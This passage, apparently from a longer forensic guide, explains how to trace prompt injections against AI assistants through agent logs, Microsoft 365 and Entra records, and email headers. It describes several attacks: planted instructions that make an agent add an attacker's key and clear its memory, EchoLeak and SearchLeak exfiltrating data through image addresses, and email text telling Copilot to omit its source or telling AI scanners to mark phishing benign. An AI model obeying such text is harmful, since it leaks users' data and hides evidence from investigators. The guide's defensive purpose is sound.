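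### Comparing the actions with the request

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for use after an incident and works from the log, without rerunning the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. Instructions on the release page make the agent add the attacker's access key to the account and, later, clear its own memory. The malicious steps are mixed in with the legitimate ones and share no data with each other. Someone who investigates only the cleared memory could miss the key, which still lets the attacker in.

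The method starts from the suspicious tool call:

1. It finds the call in the log and goes back to the user request that came before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and works out which item led to each call. AgentTracer uses the answers to link the calls into chains.
3. From the request and a library of common operations, AgentTracer works out which actions, targets and conditions the user authorised. Sending a report, for example, normally includes finding and opening it.
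4. It marks every call that falls outside that authorisation.
5. It follows the marked calls backwards from the suspicious one. If the chain begins in outside content, AgentTracer reports that content as the source. Otherwise it doesn't attribute the event to an injection, since the agent may simply have made a mistake.

The method identified the log line where the hostile content entered for 93% of attacks in one set of logs and 95% in the other. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it scored 94%, while the best existing tracing method scored 76% and the coding agent Codex, told only to trace the attack, scored 70%. All of these logs came from successful attacks with a known suspicious call, so the figures don't measure how well it works when nobody has noticed anything wrong. On harmless logs, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps.

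Yao and colleagues didn't test their method against an attacker who knows how it works. The recorded reasoning is an obvious target, because a planted instruction could include a plausible reason for the agent to repeat. When they replaced the links drawn from the reasoning with the order of events, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%.

The table gives the test conditions and costs.

| Method | Test cases | Models | Cost |
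|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | Six sets of questions and summaries, with planted instructions or false statements | Llama 3.1 8B in the main tests; answers from 12 models, including GPT-5 | 6 to 44 seconds per answer on a data-centre graphics processor |
| AttriGuard | 882 AgentDojo attack cases and 400 from Agent Security Bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | About twice the tokens |
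| AgentSentry | 949 AgentDojo attack cases and 97 harmless tasks per model | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Qwen3-Max | About twice the time and tokens under attack; 2.2 times the time and 2.5 times the tokens on harmless tasks |
| AgentTracer | 600 attack logs from AgentDyn and InjecAgent, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls | DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the tracing | Relative figures only: searching the full history took 31% more time and 51% more tokens than AgentTracer's narrowed search |

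AttriGuard, AgentSentry and AgentTracer all look for outside text that took control of the agent, so they could miss the simplest version of Dana's case, where the attacker only replaces the account number. Both attacks that got past AgentSentry in the modified set similarly presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentTracer would probably accept the false number too, because it lets a file supply the payee when the user has asked the agent to pay the bill in that file. For this kind of attack, swapping in an earlier version of the document is a better test.

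### What the agent has to record

None of this is possible if the company kept only a list of file names. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and their definition of an agent trace is a useful guide to what to keep. Together with the conditions that AgentSentry holds fixed between reruns, it gives this list:

- the standing instructions, the user's request and the exact retrieved passages, along with the searches that found them;
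- every tool call with its details, and everything the tool returned;
- everything the agent read from or wrote to memory, and any messages between agents;
- the agent's intermediate conclusions and its final response;
- the model version, its settings and the list of available tools.

AgentTracer also needs the reasoning that the agent recorded before each call. Copilot's audit record lacks much of this information, so an investigator who reruns Dana's request from exported files is testing a reconstruction of the context.

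The survey also distinguishes between what influenced an action and what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without being evidence that the payment was due. Logs that record only the order of events, or only the sources cited in an answer, lose this distinction. The survey also calls for each record to show how the system produced it and what protects it from later changes. Few of the works it reviewed reported any protection against tampering. This is a serious gap, because an attacker who can edit the log can lead investigators to the wrong document. The survey covers a curated selection of work, so other work on this may exist.

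### When the behaviour won't repeat

The investigator should start by rerunning the full context, because the provider may have updated the model since the incident. If the unwanted action appears in 0 of 20 runs, the test cannot show that any item made the action more likely, and its results are not evidence about the original incident. The investigator can repeat the test on the old version if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, AttnTrace and AgentTracer can still be used, because they work from the recorded answer or log and don't need the model to repeat the action.

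Reducing the randomness in a model's settings makes repeated runs more alike, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be identical. In a separate trial of AgentSentry on a local agent called OpenClaw, seven of 120 attacks raised no alarm, and Zhang and colleagues attributed one of the seven to variation between runs. AgentSentry's published results used one rerun per condition. That keeps a live system fast, but an investigator should do far more reruns before accusing someone of planting text.

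Influence that builds up over several turns is the hardest to trace. Zhang and colleagues created 96 longer attacks that used delayed triggers, stored memories or instructions spread over several items, and 11 got past AgentSentry. Half of the attacks aimed to make the agent send the right person a message containing material from files it had no reason to open, so that the final call would look normal. Seven of these 48 attacks succeeded, rising to 43 when the researchers switched off the part of AgentSentry that looks for a trend across steps.

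Removing the original document from the last turn may also change nothing if the agent has already copied its content into a summary or a memory. The investigator has to remove the document from the turn where it first came in and rerun everything after it. If the attack crossed into a new conversation, she also needs the record of what the agent stored in the earlier one. Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 45 such cases and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

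## Establishing which account changed a workplace document, and how it was signed in

If the tests on Dana's request show that the late-night edit to the terms document caused the false payment, the company still has to find out whose account made the edit and how that account was signed in.

Microsoft 365 keeps the evidence in three places. The document's version history holds the text as it stood after each save. The audit log records changes to the file, with the account and usually an IP address. The sign-in log of Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, records details of the sign-in, such as the second factor, the device, the result of the company's access policies and the assessed risk.

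An investigator works through them in that order, but should export the sign-in log first because it expires soonest. Sign-in logs last seven days, or 30 with a premium Entra licence, according to Microsoft's *Find users who have signed in*. Microsoft says standard audit records last 180 days. It also lets companies keep sign-in records for longer by copying them to a storage account, but they have to set this up in advance.

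Some invented dates illustrate this. The purchasing manager typed her password into the fake page on 3 March. The attacker edited the terms late on 10 March, Dana made her request on 12 March, and the timber merchant phoned on 19 March. By then the sign-in records for the edit were nine days old. Under the seven-day limit they would be gone, and the company could show only that the purchasing manager's account had made the change.

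### Finding the edit that introduced the passage

The version the assistant read may not be the one that introduced the hostile sentence, so an investigator who looks only at that version could question the wrong person. Suppose a colleague corrected a delivery address on Wednesday morning and saved version 16, which Copilot read the next day. The version history shows her name beside version 16, but the white sentence is also in version 15, which was saved under the purchasing manager's account at 23:40 on Tuesday, and is missing from version 14.

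The comparison should use the text extracted from each version, because the sentence is invisible on screen. If there are many versions, the investigator can check the middle one and keep halving the remaining range, which takes at most six checks for forty versions. This assumes that the sentence stayed in the document after it was added. If the attacker removed it and put it back, halving may find only one of the two edits that added it.

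If the passage is already in the earliest version, the investigator has to find the upload or copy that created the file and trace the file back to its source.

If a version is missing, SharePoint may have deleted it automatically under a storage limit, or a person may have deleted it. Microsoft logs manual deletions as FileVersionRecycled for one version and FileVersionsAllRecycled for the whole history. Manually deleted versions go to the site's recycle bin, so the investigator may still be able to recover them.

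When several people co-author a document at the same time, one saved version can contain changes from all of them, although the version list shows only one name. The investigator should list every account with a modification event between the previous version and this one, and treat each as a possible author.

### Matching the edit to an event

The investigator next searches the audit log for the terms document's ListItemUniqueId, which they copied from Dana's Copilot record. An edit made in Word or a browser normally appears as FileModified. A new file appears as FileUploaded, and a change that arrives through the OneDrive sync app, which keeps copies of shared files on a computer, appears as FileSyncUploadedFull.

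The times in the log won't always match the version history exactly. After logging a FileModified event, Microsoft waits five minutes before logging another for the same user and document. If the person keeps editing, the log may show FileModifiedExtended, which covers up to three hours of continuous work. Someone could therefore start editing at 23:40 and type the hostile sentence at 23:58 without producing a separate FileModified event, so the search should start well before the time on the version.

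FileModified also covers changes to a document's properties, such as its title, so a matching event doesn't establish that the account changed the wording. This is why the version comparison comes first.

A burst of events around an edit isn't suspicious by itself, because a single edit can produce several audit log rows. Petri's *Office 365 Audit Logging Generates Lots of Data* lists six or seven for labelling a document, updating its title and editing its properties. Petri's *Interpreting SharePoint Online Audit Records* adds that AutoSave increases the number.

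Once the investigator has the event, its UserId gives the account and its UserType shows whether that account belongs to an ordinary user, a guest or an application. Three other fields are easy to misread:

- **ClientIP** is the network address, but not always the editor's. When someone works in Office on the web, Microsoft may record the address of its own server instead.
- **UserAgent** describes the browser or program. The browser or program supplies this description itself, so an attacker can fake it.
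- **DeviceId** appears only for devices that the company has registered or joined to its network. Its absence means little for an edit made in a browser. Smikar's *SharePoint Audit Log Noise* (2026), from a company that sells monitoring software, explains that requests from Word and Excel Online come from Microsoft's servers and show up as an unmanaged device, because there is no device in the path.

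### Joining the event to a sign-in

When someone signs in, Entra gives their browser or app an access token, a temporary pass that it presents to services such as SharePoint. The app can usually use a refresh token to get more access tokens without asking the person to sign in again. Each access token has its own token identifier, and all the tokens from one sign-in share a session identifier. Microsoft calls these "linkable identifiers" because an investigator can use them to connect a file change to the sign-in behind it.

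Microsoft uses different names for the same values in its two logs:

| What it identifies | Entra sign-in log | SharePoint audit log |
|---|---|---|
| The account | User ID | UserObjectId |
| The session | Session ID | AADSessionId, inside AppAccessContext |
| The access token | Unique Token Identifier | UniqueTokenId, inside AppAccessContext |
| The device | Device ID | DeviceId |
| When the authentication for the token took place | Date | IssuedAtTime, inside AppAccessContext |

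The investigator copies UniqueTokenId from the file event and searches the sign-in log for the same value to find the request that produced the token. Searching for AADSessionId then finds the other sign-in entries from that session, including the one where somebody entered a password or other proof of identity.

Both searches have to cover interactive and non-interactive sign-ins, which Microsoft stores in separate tables. A sign-in is interactive when a person provides something like a password, a fingerprint or a code, and non-interactive when an app uses a token it already has. Someone who searches only the interactive table may miss the record of the sign-in that produced the token for the edit.

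Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Introduces Linkable Token Identifiers for Audit Events* recommends finding everything done in a session by searching the audit log for the session identifier as a keyword, because the field has different names in different services. Its script also collects all the user's sessions from the previous 30 days, since one person can have several open at once and only one may be suspicious.

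### The invented incident in log rows

These are the relevant rows for the purchasing manager's account, with identifiers shortened. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time, one hour behind the company's clocks, so 23:40 in the office appears as 22:40.

| Time (UTC) | Record | IP address | Device ID | Session | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 07:02 | Interactive sign-in | 192.0.2.10 | D5 | S40 | T101 |
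| 3 March, 13:12 | Interactive sign-in | 203.0.113.40 | None | S71 | T118 |
| 10 March, 22:31 | Non-interactive sign-in | 203.0.113.40 | None | S71 | T304 |
| 10 March, 22:40 | FileModified, terms document | 198.51.100.9 | None | S71 | T304 |

The investigator starts with the file event. The editor used Word in a browser, so the event's IP address, 198.51.100.9, belongs to a Microsoft server. The investigator can't tell from this event alone where the editor was.

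Token T304 matches the non-interactive sign-in from 203.0.113.40 nine minutes earlier, when nobody typed a password. Session S71 began on the afternoon of 3 March, when somebody signed in from the same address with the manager's password and second factor. The manager had signed in at the office that morning on her work laptop, D5, in a different session.

A relayed phishing attack can leave this behind. The fake page passed whatever she typed to Microsoft's real sign-in page, and the attacker kept the session that Microsoft issued in return. Microsoft's *Strengthen identity threat detection and response with linkable token identifiers* (2025) describes a real case in which an attacker did this to a user without phishing-resistant authentication. The attacker then moved to Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data, and created applications to keep access and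 extract data.

Session S71 also gives the investigator a way to find other files the attacker touched.

### Reading the authentication conditions

A completed second factor doesn't prove that a sign-in was legitimate. The manager approved the request on 3 March, but she thought she was signing in herself. The entry for 10 March might show the second factor as previously satisfied, because the token carries the earlier proof. An investigator who sees "multifactor authentication" beside the edit could easily conclude that the manager was at the keyboard.

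The sign-in record is a better source of information about the device than the file event. Microsoft's DeviceDetail field includes the device identifier, operating system and browser. Here the identifier is blank, which suggests a device the company doesn't manage, although some browsers don't send it even from a registered computer. Another field shows whether the token was bound to the device it was issued to. If it was, a thief would have difficulty using a copy on another device.

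ConditionalAccessStatus gives the result of the company's access policies. "Success" means that the sign-in met the policies that applied, which a thief's sign-in can also do. In this case the value is "notApplied", which means that no policy covered the sign-in, so the company's policies did nothing to block an unknown device.

RiskLevelDuringSignIn gives Microsoft's assessment of the sign-in's risk at the time, and RiskEventTypes_V2 lists reasons such as an anonymised address or unfamiliar features. A value of "none" means only that Microsoft assigned no risk. A value of "hidden" means the company lacks the licence or setting needed to see the assessment. RiskState can change later, such as when an administrator dismisses the risk or confirms a compromise, so the investigator should note who made that decision and when.

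Some investigators check sign-ins in the general audit log instead of Entra's own sign-in log. Microsoft warns that a ResultStatus of "Succeeded" in the general log means only that the web request worked. The LogonError field shows whether the person got in.

### Other explanations for the edit

The evidence so far fits a stolen session, but the investigator should check it against the alternatives before putting a conclusion in writing.

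| Explanation | What it would leave in the logs |
|---|---|
| The account's owner | Usually a familiar device and network, in a session that also contains her ordinary work |
| A phished session | Her account, but a separate session, often from an unfamiliar device or network |
| A token or cookie copied from her computer | Her own session identifier, used from a second address or browser |
| A guest | UserType 10 in the file event and "guest" in the sign-in log, with the guest's home organisation |
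| An anonymous sharing link | An AnonymousLinkUsed event and a user name beginning "urn:spo:anon#", with no account to join to a sign-in |
| An application | A UserType for an application or service principal, or the user name app@sharepoint, often with the application's name |
| A sync client | FileSyncUploadedFull, sometimes with details of the computer |
| An assistant writing for a user | The user's account, with a Copilot record listing the file as created or modified, or an entry in the sign-in log's Agent field |

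The purchasing manager could have added the white sentence without knowing it. If she pasted new payment terms from a supplier's email, the sentence would have come along with the visible text. The logs would correctly show her laptop, office network and usual session. The investigator should ask her where the text came from as well as whether she made the change. Phoning her is better than emailing, because an attacker who controls her account could read the email and answer it.

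A familiar device doesn't rule out theft either. Microsoft notes that malicious activity from an unfamiliar device usually indicates remote phishing, but the same activity from a trusted device often indicates malware on that device. If malware on D5 had made the edit, the session and device would both look normal, and the evidence would be on the laptop.

The security company Elastic published a rule for detecting copied tokens, *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access*. It flags a sign-in followed within five minutes by a request to Microsoft Graph that has the same session identifier but comes from a different address. It ignores Microsoft's own network, whose servers often act for users. Elastic warns that a VPN or a switch from office Wi-Fi to a phone connection can trigger the alert. The rule would also have missed the invented attack, because the attacker kept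 the same address and waited a week. An investigator can make the same comparison by hand over a longer period.

Guests and anonymous visitors share the value 10 in UserType, so they have to be told apart by user name. Petri found in 2018 that an outsider who opened a shared file with a one-time code appeared under a name beginning "urn:spo:guest#", followed by their email address. With an anonymous link, there is no email address. Petri's *Tracking Anonymous Access to SharePoint and OneDrive Documents* took the IP address from each AnonymousLinkUsed event and searched for later activity from it, keeping only events with one of these special names. That can connect several actions to one visitor, but it can't identify the visitor. The log also shows who created the sharing link, but that person shouldn't be blamed for what someone else did with it.

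Microsoft's sharing report lists who has access to each item on a site and through what type of link. It can help rule out a guest or anonymous editor, but the investigator needs to check whether anyone has changed the permissions since the edit.

When the user is app@sharepoint, an application made the change with its own permissions. Microsoft uses such accounts for routine work like applying retention policies, and several events within a few seconds often come from one task that a user started. The next step is to check the application's name and its own sign-in records. An application can also act through a user's account. The user's name then appears in UserId, and the application's name may appear in AppAccessContext. The attacker may have created the application, as in Microsoft's phishing case.

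The time on a sync event is the time of the upload. If the manager's laptop had been offline since Tuesday afternoon, a change made at 15:00 could be logged at 23:40, when the laptop reconnected. Anyone who sat down at the unlocked laptop could also have edited the local copy, and the sync app would have uploaded the change under her account.

If an assistant wrote the sentence, investigators also have to find out where it got the text, because it may have taken it from another hostile document. In the invented case, there is no Copilot record for the manager's account around 23:40 and no sign of an application or sync client. The main alternative to theft is therefore that the manager wrote the sentence herself while working late on an unfamiliar device.

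### Weighing the clues

The network was new for this account and the device was unmanaged. Both clues favour theft, but they are also consistent with the manager working on her own laptop in a hotel. How strongly each clue favours theft depends on how much more often it appears when a thief makes an edit than when the owner does. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio.

These rates are invented:

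| Clue | Edits by a thief | Edits by the owner | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Unmanaged device | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| Both together | 75% | 2.5% | 30 |

Suppose that before seeing either clue the investigator thought theft much less likely than an edit by the owner, with odds of 1 to 9. If the clues were independent, she could multiply by both ratios:

*1 × 20 × 5 : 9 = 100 : 9*

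The probability of theft would be 100/109, or about 92%.

But the clues overlap. The manager tends to take her own laptop when she travels, so a new network and an unmanaged device often appear together innocently. If they were independent, only 0.72% of her edits (4% of 18%) would have both, but in the table 2.5% do. The correct ratio for the pair is therefore 30, which makes the odds of theft 30 to 9 and the probability 30/39, or about 77%. Once the investigator knows about the new network, the unmanaged device multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

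Nobody has good figures for thieves' habits, and the starting odds are a judgement too. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same two clues would give a probability of theft of only 23%. The calculation compares only two explanations, so it can't show that malware or a pasted email is unlikely. Its main use is to stop an investigator from counting one business trip as two separate signs of theft.

A clue unrelated to travel adds much more. Suppose the manager still has the phishing email, and it arrived ten minutes before session S71 began. If that is ten times as likely under theft as under an innocent edit, the odds of theft rise from 30:9 to 300:9, a probability of about 97%. The investigator could then reasonably report that a thief probably used the account. The company should end the session immediately, without waiting for the probability to get this high, because signing out an innocent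 employee does little harm.

### When the records are incomplete

An IP address identifies a connection, which everyone in an office may share, so an edit from the office address may not have come from the manager's desk. A VPN can make her seem to be in another country, and an attacker can rent a connection in her city. Entra works out the location from the IP address, so the location adds little to the address itself.

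Identifiers can be missing for ordinary reasons, so a blank field is not evidence that someone tampered with the log. Microsoft states that some aggregated entries and background processes in the Exchange email logs lack them. It gives no such warning for SharePoint, but the session and token fields are optional there too. Microsoft fills in UniqueTokenId only if an Entra token is available for the request. Records from before July 2025, when Microsoft announced the identifiers' general availability across these services, may also lack them.

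Without an identifier, the investigator can match the account, time and address. This match is weaker, especially if the manager had two sessions open, because the edit could have come from either. The report should make clear which method the investigator used.

### Whose risk does a Defender alert describe?

Defender has built-in alerts for prompt injection attempts in Copilot, including attempts that come from a SharePoint file. Microsoft says they cover attempts "originating from risky users, risky IPs, or risky sessions". A reader could take "originating from" to refer to the person who planted the text.

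It more likely means the person using Copilot. Microsoft says the alerts connect Copilot activity with its other threat signals, and the user in a Copilot record is the person who sent the prompt. Microsoft doesn't say that Defender looks up whoever last edited the file and checks that account's risk. An investigator can do both by hand, starting from the file reference in the Copilot record.

Microsoft gives disabling a user as an example of a response to an alert. That could stop an attacker who typed a hostile prompt, but if the hostile text came from a file, it could lock out Dana and leave the purchasing manager's stolen session running. Before disabling anyone, the responder should check whether the account in the alert also edited the file. The same account can do both, for instance when a thief plants the text and then uses Copilot to see whether it works.

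In the invented case, there would be no alert to misread, because Copilot's classifier missed the sentence and Dana's own account showed no sign of risk.

### Google Drive

The same order works for a document in Google Drive, but the records are matched differently. Google Docs has a version history that highlights each editor's changes, which helps when several people worked on a document at once. An administrator can look up the document's identifier in the Drive log to find the account, the type of event and usually the IP address. Sign-ins are in a separate log.

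Google's logs don't use Microsoft's field names, and they may not record a session identifier for both sign-ins and edits. An administrator can check beforehand by signing in, editing a test document and comparing the two records. If they share no identifier, the investigator has to match the edit to a sign-in by account, IP address and time, and can easily miss a session that started days before the edit.

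## Tracing emails, web pages, code and other content from outside

The company could trace the edit to the terms document because it controlled the accounts and kept the logs. If the hostile sentence had arrived in an email from a stranger, the stranger's mail provider would hold the sign-in records and might not release them without a court order. The investigator would then have to work from public information and what the company's own systems recorded when the content arrived.

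### How mail servers check a sender

Anyone can type any name and address into the From line of an email. An email also has a return address, which most people never see, that mail servers use to report delivery failures. The receiving server can run three checks on these addresses, all using DNS, the public directory where domain owners publish their domains' technical records.

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework)** checks the return address. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list and checks whether it includes the IP address of the server that is connecting.
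2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail)** checks the content. The sending server hashes the body, signs the hash and some of the headers with a private key, and adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the message. The receiving server gets the matching public key from DNS. If anyone has changed the signed text on the way, the check fails.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance)** connects these results to the From line. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM and the domain that passed matches the From domain. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, the two domains only have to belong to the same organisation.

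In another invented case, Dana's company receives an email with new payment terms. The From address is at timber.example, the timber merchant's domain.

| Check | What the server examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | A return address at bulkmail.example, sent from 203.0.113.77 | Pass |
| DKIM | A signature by bulkmail.example | Pass |
| DMARC | A From address at timber.example | Fail, because both passes were for another domain |

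Stalwart, which makes mail-server software, describes a DKIM pass on its own as "just a true statement about some domain". Here the domain is bulkmail.example, but someone who saw only the two passes might conclude that the merchant had sent the email.

A message that fails DMARC can still reach the mailbox. The domain's owner publishes a preference for how receivers should handle failures, but *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the specification from the internet standards body IETF, leaves the decision to the receiver. The current version dates from 20 May 2026. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), it has receivers use a series of DNS lookups, instead of a shared list of domain suffixes, to work out which organisation a domain belongs to. Rerunning the check on an old message could therefore occasionally give a different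 result.

Failures often have innocent causes. If a colleague's old address forwards mail automatically, the forwarding server isn't on the sender's SPF list. If a mailing list adds a footer, the DKIM signature no longer matches the body. The IETF's draft *Sender Authentication BCP* (2023) says that a failure alone may be evidence of malicious intent once every other explanation has been ruled out, but that ruling them out is hard.

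### Which headers to believe

The receiving server writes the results of its authentication checks in a header called Authentication-Results. A sender can add a fake one, so the investigator should use only the header that the company's own server wrote. She also needs the original message file, because forwarding the email to her would create a new message with new headers.

Each server that handles a message adds a Received header above the existing ones. In the invented case there are three:

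| Position | Content | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The company's mailbox server received the message from the company's gateway at 08:02:11 | Yes |
| Middle | The gateway received it from 203.0.113.77 at 08:02:09 | Yes |
| Bottom | mail.timber.example received it from a computer called accounts-pc at 08:01:50 | No, because the sender could have typed this line |

The investigator reads down the headers and stops at the last one written by a server the company runs or pays for. That header gives the address of the outside server that connected to the gateway. The address usually belongs to a mail provider, so it doesn't identify the sender's computer. Only the provider can connect the message to an account, and it will need the message identifier and the exact time to do so.

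She should save the DKIM public key with the message. Domain owners replace their keys from time to time, and once the old key disappears from DNS, nobody can repeat the check without a copy. She should also look at how much of the message the signature covered, because DKIM allows a sender to sign only the first part of the body, so someone could add text at the end.

An email can contain two bodies, one in plain text and one in HTML, the format of web pages. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that in some recent attacks the two are completely different. The mail program displays the HTML version while an assistant may read a planted instruction in the plain text, so the investigator should extract both.

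### Why a pass doesn't identify a person

An attacker can register a domain such as timber-accounts.example, publish correct records for it and pass all three checks. The checks would establish that the message came from that domain. A person, or software that compares the domain with those of known suppliers, would still have to notice that the merchant has never used it.

Emails from a stolen mailbox are harder to spot because they come from the correct domain. Barracuda, an email security company, ran a simulation in which the attacker began with one employee's account and used Copilot to draft a phishing email in that employee's style. The CEO clicked the link, and the attacker took over the CEO's account. *Your email knows where your money is* (Chadha) reports that the attacker then asked the finance team to change the bank details for a pending transfer of $247,500, and the team did.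 The request came from the CEO's real mailbox, so a perfect DMARC result would have been accurate but would not have exposed the fraud.

Stalwart points out that a DKIM signature also doesn't record who the message was for. Someone who receives a signed message can resend it unchanged to thousands of strangers, and the signature will still be valid. A successor, DKIM2, is meant to deal with this, but DNSAI's *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk* says it is still only a proposal.

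### EchoLeak and the email that Copilot didn't mention

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed one email and no click. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that it worked with any sender address, so an attacker could have used their own domain that passed every check.

The researchers wrote the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and Microsoft's injection classifier missed them. They also made the email long, with headings on topics such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot put the most sensitive information from its context into the address of an image, which the employee's browser automatically tried to load. Microsoft's page blocked images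 from unknown domains, so the researchers pointed the address to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched the attacker's page for the browser, with the stolen information in the request.

The email also said that, for compliance reasons, its "recipient" should never refer to it, and Copilot left it out of its cited sources. An investigator relying on those citations would have missed the email. The audit log's list of accessed resources is a better place to look, followed by the email's headers.

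The company's network records would be of limited use. They would show the attacker's server only if they kept full addresses. If they kept only domain names, they would show a browser contacting Microsoft Teams. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the request reaching the attacker's server could come from Microsoft's own machines. ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, could leave even less evidence, because OpenAI's servers made the outgoing request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the theft might not appear in the victim's browser or the company's device records.

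Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no action by the user.

### The phishing emails Barracuda reported in October 2026

Criminals also send emails with hidden instructions. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported finding such instructions inside harmless-looking messages, and on 7 October 2026 the company described a campaign aimed at both recipients and their assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email had a password-protected attachment, which is hard for a filter to inspect, and included the password in the message. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could make an assistant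 present it as legitimate or urgent.

The sample looked like internal correspondence because the From and To lines listed the same mailbox. It came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that rely on sender reputation.

Matching addresses don't prove who sent an email, since a sender can type both. Mascellino's article gives no SPF, DKIM or DMARC results, so we can't tell whether the attacker forged the address or someone had taken over a real mailbox. An investigator with the original message could check. If DMARC failed, she should find out why the company's filter accepted the email anyway. If it passed, she should quickly tell the public body that it may have a compromised account.

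Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Another of its real-world examples was an invoice email containing hidden instructions for the summarising AI. They were to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details, which Dana could also have approved.

Some hidden text targets the security filter. An email from September 2025 posed as a Booking.com invoice and included instructions for AI scanners to classify it as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. Other phishers try to make an email look harmless by hiding a newsletter or a whole romance novel in tiny type. Sublime Security, an email security company, saw a few dozen cases in one week but had not seen the trick work, according to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*. An AI filter's verdict is therefore weak evidence about an email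 that may contain text written to influence the filter. The wording of an email can't make it pass SPF, DKIM or DMARC, because these checks are ordinary calculations.

### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation from outside usually arrives as an email with a calendar file attached. The organiser's name in that file doesn't prove who sent it, so the investigator should find the email and check its headers. If calendar software added the event automatically, the event can stay in the calendar after someone deletes the email. If a calendar service sent the invitation for a user, the domain that passes email authentication may be the service's, and only the service can identify the account that sent it.

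### Web pages

A web page has no headers to show who wrote it. The best evidence of what an assistant read is the copy it fetched, with the page's address and the time of the fetch, but many products don't keep that copy.

Public archives such as the Wayback Machine store dated copies of web pages. If the copy from 1 March lacks a hostile passage and the copy from 20 March contains it, someone probably added it between those dates. But these copies don't establish what an assistant received on 12 March. The investigator should also save the current page, with an ordinary download tool rather than an AI assistant.

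Registration records usually show when a domain was registered and which company sold it. A privacy service often hides the owner's name, and an attacker can give a false one. Public logs of website certificates can show when a site first appeared and sometimes which other sites share its certificate. Historical DNS data may show which company hosted the page on a given day. Like a mail provider, that company may have the customer's details but not share them.

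The age of the domain helps show whether the attacker built the site or added content to someone else's. If the domain was registered two days before the attack, the attacker probably built the site. If a gardening club has owned it for ten years, the attacker more likely broke in or posted a comment, and the club may have logs that would help.

A server can also send different text to different visitors. Many AI tools identify themselves in the User-Agent header, and some connect from published IP addresses. An attacker can send the hostile passage to those visitors and a clean page to everyone else, including the investigator.

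She can test for this by requesting the page twice from an isolated machine, once as an ordinary browser and once with the assistant's User-Agent, and comparing the extracted text. Some sites send AI tools a simplified page for good reasons, so she has to read any extra text before drawing conclusions. If the two versions match, the server may be choosing which page to send by IP address, which is much harder to imitate, or the attacker may have removed the passage. The requests could also alert an attacker who watches the server's logs.

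### Instructions inside a link

An attacker can hide an instruction in the address of a harmless page. In an example from Microsoft's March 2026 post, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. The attacker has added an instruction after a # sign at the end of the address. Browsers use this part, called the fragment, to jump to a place on the page, and they never send it to the server. The analyst's summarising tool puts the full address into the model's context, so the model reads the instruction and slants its summary. Microsoft based this illustrative scenario on an earlier demonstration called HashJack.

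The news site never received the instruction, so neither its logs nor an archived copy of the article will contain it. The investigator has to look in the email, the analyst's browser history and any log of the tool's prompts. If the link in the email doesn't show the instruction, she should check where it leads, because a redirect can add a fragment. The best lead to the author is whoever sent the email or controls the redirect.

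Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), which the data-security company published in June, describes a one-click attack on Copilot's search page that uses a link to Microsoft's own site. The page's address can include a search query after the letter q. Copilot treated any text there as an instruction, so a link could make it search the victim's email and put a message's title into the address of an image. The browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing, before Microsoft's software had made the image's code harmless. The request went to Bing, which Microsoft's page allowed, and Bing's image search then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen title.

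Checking the link's domain would have shown a genuine Microsoft address. Unlike a fragment, the query reaches the server, so Microsoft could have a record of it. But Copilot received the text as a prompt from a signed-in employee, so a prompt log would probably list the attacker's words as the employee's, even though the employee had only clicked a link.

Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links whose query contains HTML tags or instructions to put data into image addresses. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* also recommends looking for unusual connections to Bing's image pages. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation. Varonis had earlier used a genuine Microsoft link in a similar attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*.

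These links can arrive by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp, so tracing one means going back to the message that contained it.

### Code repositories

Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, stores each set of changes as a commit. A commit includes an author name, an email address and a date, which come from settings on the programmer's computer, where anyone can enter a colleague's name. Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers these details, so a reader can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the name since the commit was made, but the name may have been false already.

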